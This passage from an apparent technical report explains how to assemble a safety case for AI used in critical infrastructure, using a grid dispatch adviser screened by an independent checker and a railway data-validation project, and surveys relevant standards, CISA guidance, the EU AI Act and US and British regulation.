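Existing practice without AI lies between the two positions. Nobody approves each scan of a PLC. ERCOT (2025) has an operator make sure that each dispatch solution "has solved and is reasonable", which is a much lighter check than reviewing every power plant's target. For the tank, human approval of each AI command would add little safety, because the switching level follows from a few measured quantities and the fallback is a closed valve. Approval is worth much more when an action is slow and hard to reverse, such as disconnecting a large transformer, or when engineers doubt that the specification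 is complete.

Reviewers can also check dispatches after they have been carried out. Spending one minute on each of the grid adviser's 105,120 yearly dispatches would take 1,752 hours, roughly one full-time job. In the same time, reviewers could spend 100 minutes on each of the most unusual 1 per cent, such as those close to a limit or very different from the conventional solver's answer. A hundred minutes is long enough to find the missing rule that let a bad dispatch through, although the review comes too late to stop that dispatch. A dispatch that breaks an unwritten rule may look ordinary, however, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the rest.

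## Assembling the safety case under existing standards and law

Before an AI goes into service, somebody has to combine the proofs, test results, trial logs and operating rules into a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator uses the safety case to decide whether to put the AI into service, and an independent assessor or regulator checks it for weak points.

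### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "Dangerous dispatches from this adviser reach the grid less than once in ten years". Its writers divide this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly, then explain why the smaller claims together justify the top claim.

Writing the argument down often exposes a missing claim. For example, a report can call a checker "formally verified" without mentioning that the proof depends on the line ratings in the grid model. A safety case needs separate evidence for those ratings.

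Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, now favour a stricter form called Assurance 2.0. Engineers using it also record the doubts that could undermine each claim, and aim to leave no known doubt that would change the decision. They can remove a doubt with new evidence, redesign the system to avoid it, or accept it and write down why. For example, if an assessor worries that an unverified compiler has introduced an error into the checker, the company could build a second copy with a different compiler and compare the results.

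### An outline for the grid dispatch adviser

The adviser proposes a dispatch every five minutes, and a checker sits between it and the power plants. The top claim of the safety case could be that dangerous dispatches reach the grid less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, the upper limit for SIL 1. In outline, the case could rest on seven claims.

| Claim | Rests on | Main evidence | Recorded doubt |
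|---|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only dispatches that meet the written limits, given the grid model and the readings | A proof | A machine-checked proof about the checker's code | The compiler may have introduced an error |
| The written limits cover the ways a dispatch can endanger people or equipment | Tests and expert review | A hazard analysis and a set of deliberately dangerous dispatches | Nobody can test a hazard that nobody has thought of |
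| The grid model and the readings are accurate enough | An assumption, with monitoring | Safety margins and a second source of measurements | A crew may have moved a switch by hand |
| The power plants receive exactly the accepted dispatch, before it expires | Tests | Attempts to send altered and expired dispatches | An attacker may control the link after the checker |
| If the checker accepts nothing, the fallback keeps the grid in balance | Tests | Drills with the conventional optimiser and emergency targets | The fallback may use the same faulty data |
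| Staff never bypass the checker, and they update its figures when equipment changes | Operating rules | Access records and audits | People may take shortcuts in an emergency |
| The AI proposes at most 105 dangerous dispatches a year | Tests | Shadow running in every season | The supplier may change the model |

The proof supports only the first claim. The top claim allows 0.0876 dangerous dispatches a year (10⁻⁵ × 8,760 hours), or about one every 11 years. If one in 1,000 of the AI's 105 dangerous proposals a year breaks only a rule that nobody wrote down, 0.105 a year will get through, and the operator will miss the target even with a perfect checker.

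To support the second claim, the operator could ask engineers who have not seen the written limits to devise dangerous dispatches. The operator would then count how many the checker accepts. By the rule of three, about 3,600 rejections with no acceptances would support a miss rate below one in 1,200, which is just enough. The estimate holds only if the devised dispatches resemble the AI's real mistakes, so the engineers should include variations on errors from the shadow run.

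The claims also share one allowance for dangerous dispatches. If inaccurate grid data let through 0.05 a year, only 0.0376 a year would remain for everything else, and the written limits could miss no more than about one proposal in 2,800. Separate teams often work on the data and the written limits, so each could meet its own target while the total exceeded the allowance.

The case must also specify when it stops applying. A new model version undermines the last claim, and a new transmission line may undermine the second and third. The operator can list these events in its procedures and suspend the adviser's authority after any of them until somebody has reviewed the affected claims.

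### Where the argument is likely to go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways AI assurance can fail. It can address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public and others with a stake in the decision.

The first often happens because engineers draw the system boundary too narrowly. A case that covers only the AI model would leave out the staff, the data links and the way updates arrive. Bloomfield and Rushby cite as a warning the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, in which a faulty update to a security product disabled millions of Windows computers. A grid company whose adviser, checker and fallback all ran on such computers could have lost all three in one morning.

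They criticise AI developers' safety frameworks for relying on weak techniques such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and adjusting the model afterwards. They compare this to the fox guarding the henhouse. Critical-systems engineers would expect an independent component to compensate for whatever they cannot establish about the model.

Bloomfield and Rushby set out the traditional process in eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system should do, look for hazards and write safety requirements. They confirm that the requirements deal with the hazards, specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and assemble the assurance case. In their view, the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal explicitly covers only three of these steps, through its world model, safety specification and verifier. It leaves out hazard analysis, the validation of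 requirements and the assurance case, which they consider the most important, difficult and failure-prone steps.

Their evidence comes from aviation. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements, even though the industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis and testing. They trace all the failures to the requirements or to earlier steps. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. The software responded to false readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

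This record comes from an industry that verifies software slowly and at great expense, so it does not show that verification is unimportant. AI-written PLC programs still fail much more basic checks. But an operator with a sound checker should expect most of the remaining danger to come from mistakes in identifying hazards and writing requirements.

Safeguards can also introduce hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, which engineers must add to the hazard analysis because it can fail. Similarly, the dispatch checker could leave the control room with no acceptable dispatch during a storm.

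### The guidance of December 2025

The most direct official advice on AI in operational technology is the guidance that CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven other agencies published on 3 December 2025. The agencies come from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The guidance is voluntary and does not override any law.

In a table of risks, the guidance warns against using language models for safety decisions, citing unreliability and hallucination. "Safety" in the guidance always means functional safety, the protection of people and property from the physical system. Deciding whether to trip an overheating pump is clearly a safety decision. Choosing which power plant should produce an extra 10 MW is harder to classify, because the purpose is economic but a bad choice could overload a line. In the outline above, the language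 model only proposes a dispatch and the checker decides whether it is safe, which seems compatible with the advice.

CISA wants operators to have failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace it. People should also take part in critical decisions.

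Operators should also demand information from suppliers, and can use it as evidence in the safety case. A supplier should disclose where its products contain AI and where the model runs, and warn customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. The operator should control whether AI features are on. CISA also recommends first asking whether an established technology would do the job.

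The guidance does not give a tolerable rate of dangerous errors or a method for setting one. Its worked example, an AI that predicts generator failures, limits data traffic to 80 per cent of network bandwidth and aims to cut downtime by 25 per cent, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". Operators must also decide for themselves when to switch back to systems without AI. The guidance mentions error-checking that keeps an agent's outputs within expected bounds, but does not specify how good the checker must be.

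Some of the guidance's vagueness is reasonable, because a single error rate would make little sense for both a maintenance tool and a reactor. But the vagueness also means that compliance with the guidance is not evidence for a numerical safety claim. CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT, that AI may not meet the safety standards for infrastructure, and that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

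### What the technical standards require

IEC 61508, which predates modern AI, recommends or discourages particular software techniques for each SIL. A table in its second edition lists AI fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. At those levels, the same table recommends a diverse monitor on a separate computer, which is close to the Simplex arrangement.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, is more useful for deciding where AI may be used. It separates AI that performs part of a safety function from AI that engineers use only during development. It also has categories for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and for AI that cannot affect it because the two are sufficiently separated. The dispatch adviser would belong in the indirect category, because its errors determine how often the checker has to act. The report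 also classifies AI components by whether existing safety standards are enough for them, additional methods are needed, or no adequate methods are known.

According to *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, the railway standard EN 50716 highly recommends formal methods at every SIL, including SIL 1 and 2, where the earlier EN 50128 only recommended them. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique normally has to justify the alternative.

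Railway standards also classify software tools by the damage they can do. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes directly to the final program. A T2 tool helps with testing or verification, so it can miss an error but cannot introduce one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can introduce errors. CLEARSY's data solver has a T2 certificate under EN 50128, which allows its use on software up to SIL 4. A language model that writes control code most resembles a T3 tool and would be hard to qualify as one. Because the solver and human reviewers check Claude's drafts, CLEARSY's safety argument does not depend on qualifying Claude.

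A certificate covers particular versions and uses. CLEARSY's experiments used a release candidate of the solver's rule engine, and a railway would have to confirm that the certificate covers the version it installs.

In aviation, the FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, whose behaviour is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Learned AI is much easier to certify under existing processes because the version in service is the same one that was tested. EASA has developed guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them in a team, and has proposed turning it into formal specifications.

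The nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada have jointly published principles for AI that call for safeguards proportionate to the AI's autonomy and the consequences of a failure. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. Control rooms can use the paper as advice, but only NERC's approved standards are binding.

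| Document | Version or date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second edition, 2010 | International standard, with a revision in preparation |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | Technical report without requirements |
| EN 50716 | 2023 | European railway software standard |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | Second issue, 2024, with proposed specifications in November 2025 | Guidance and a regulatory proposal |
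| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | First version, 2024 | Plan, not a rule |
| Joint nuclear principles | 2024 | Shared advice, not a requirement |
| NERC white paper | 2024 | Advice, not a reliability standard |

An operator can use these documents to classify the AI's role, choose techniques for the checker and qualify the tools, but none of them gives a standard procedure for showing that a language model meets a SIL.

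### Which infrastructure AI the EU treats as high-risk

The main duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI for use as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk AI remains legal, but its provider must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which the Act does not define with a number.

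These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses above, because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products under separate EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028.

A system on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of this exemption. An AI system that a private utility installs in 2027 could therefore lose its exemption in 2028 if the supplier significantly changes its design.

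Deciding what counts as a safety component is difficult. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that a component can qualify either because its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger or because its failure would endanger people or property. The July 2026 regulation clarifies the first criterion by specifying that AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation does not have a safety function.

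The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a narrower test for infrastructure. The AI must perform one of six safety functions, such as detecting dangerous situations or triggering a safe stop, and a member state must have formally identified the operator as a critical entity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a narrow gateway.

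| Treated as high-risk in the draft | Not treated as high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|
| AI pressure sensing in a water network | AI that predicts the load on a data network |
| Predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems |
| Adjusting traffic lights to live traffic | Traffic analysis that does not directly trigger changes |
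| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | AI used solely for cybersecurity |

How a predictive maintenance tool is classified depends on the systems around it. One of the six functions is detecting a need for maintenance that, if ignored, could lead directly to physical harm, but the pipeline tool is excluded because other safety systems keep working without it. In general, the European Commission wants providers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

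However, an AI system whose purpose is on the high-risk list does not stop being high-risk because a person confirms each decision. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing one high-risk task among several AI agents, because the draft treats them as a single system.

The dispatch adviser is probably not high-risk if its purpose is to reduce costs and if an independent checker and protective relays prevent dangerous overloads. It might still qualify by the second route, because a malfunction could endanger equipment if those safeguards failed. An AI that monitored dispatches and blocked dangerous ones would probably be high-risk because its purpose would be protective.

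This is another reason to build the checker without machine learning. Simple rules written by people generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI. A checker that relies on a solver needs more care, because Regulation 2026/1744 includes systems "based on search and optimisation" in its list of AI technologies. That list describes the competence of assessment bodies and does not settle whether a particular solver is AI, but an operator should take legal advice before assuming it is not.

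The draft is also a weak basis for a final decision. It dates from May 2026, two months before the new definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Several of the systems in earlier sections are regulated differently. The draft excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production from the infrastructure category. Railway and aviation products mainly follow their own safety laws, and future EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account. The July regulation also moved industrial machinery to this approach. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

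### Rules that bind operators in the United States and Britain

Both countries can hold an infrastructure operator responsible for a dangerous decision without a special AI law, because existing duties usually apply to the service, whatever technology the operator uses.

NERC's approved reliability standards are mandatory on the North American grid, and US federal regulators can enforce them with fines. Transmission operators must ensure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and they must staff their real-time control positions with certified people. An AI can help with the assessment but cannot hold the required certificate. NERC's cybersecurity standards also require control over changes to important systems, which makes unannounced model updates hard to accept.

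A US railway seeking federal certification for positive train control, which automatically stops trains to prevent certain accidents, must submit a safety plan with a hazard log and risk assessment. Water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their equipment, including automated systems, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so.

Britain relies more on general duties. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". An operator would have to justify leaving out an available safeguard, such as an independent high-level switch, and the AI's accuracy in testing would be a poor justification if the switch was cheap. Nuclear site licences require safety cases, and railway operators need a safety management system that controls the risks of new technology.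 Operators of essential services must manage risks to the computer systems behind those services and report serious incidents under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018.

These duties are an advantage for an operator with a good safety case, because the same hazard analysis, test results and change records can help meet several legal obligations. The duties also leave the operator responsible for how a product works on its own site, so a supplier's certificate is rarely enough.

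### Can certification fit a system that learns?

Some engineers object that certification suits fixed software whose workings people can trace. DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, requires developers of critical programs to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to be able to explain why each piece of code is there. A neural network has no specific instruction that keeps transmission line 1–3 below 85 MW. If it breaks that limit, nobody can trace the error to a faulty instruction, and retraining it to correct one error may change its answers for other inputs.

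Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this, and add that developers of general-purpose models cannot analyse the hazards for every customer because they do not know how each one will use the model.

The operator can certify the component around the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby also support this approach, noting that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. It approves software only for a particular function in a particular aircraft. An assessor therefore has to decide whether a power grid is safe when a specific checker screens a specific language model's output, not whether the model is safe in general.

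This reply is convincing for dispatch or track data, because the checker is ordinary software with traceable requirements and its certificate can remain valid when the AI model changes. The safety case for the whole system still needs an update, because a worse model will send the checker dangerous proposals more often.

The reply fails when no ordinary component can check the AI's answer, as with camera-based detection of people on the track, or when rejecting the answer is dangerous, as in collision avoidance. In these cases the AI performs part of the safety function, and the original objection applies almost in full, although proofs about small networks can help.

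The certified part has to include everything the verdict depends on. In CLEARSY's project, the solver is certified, but the software that converts the track database into the solver's format is not. If the converter dropped a balise, the solver could correctly approve the remaining data without examining the missing balise. CLEARSY tests the conversion and has engineers review its results. A railway would need to include that evidence in its safety case along with the solver's certificate.
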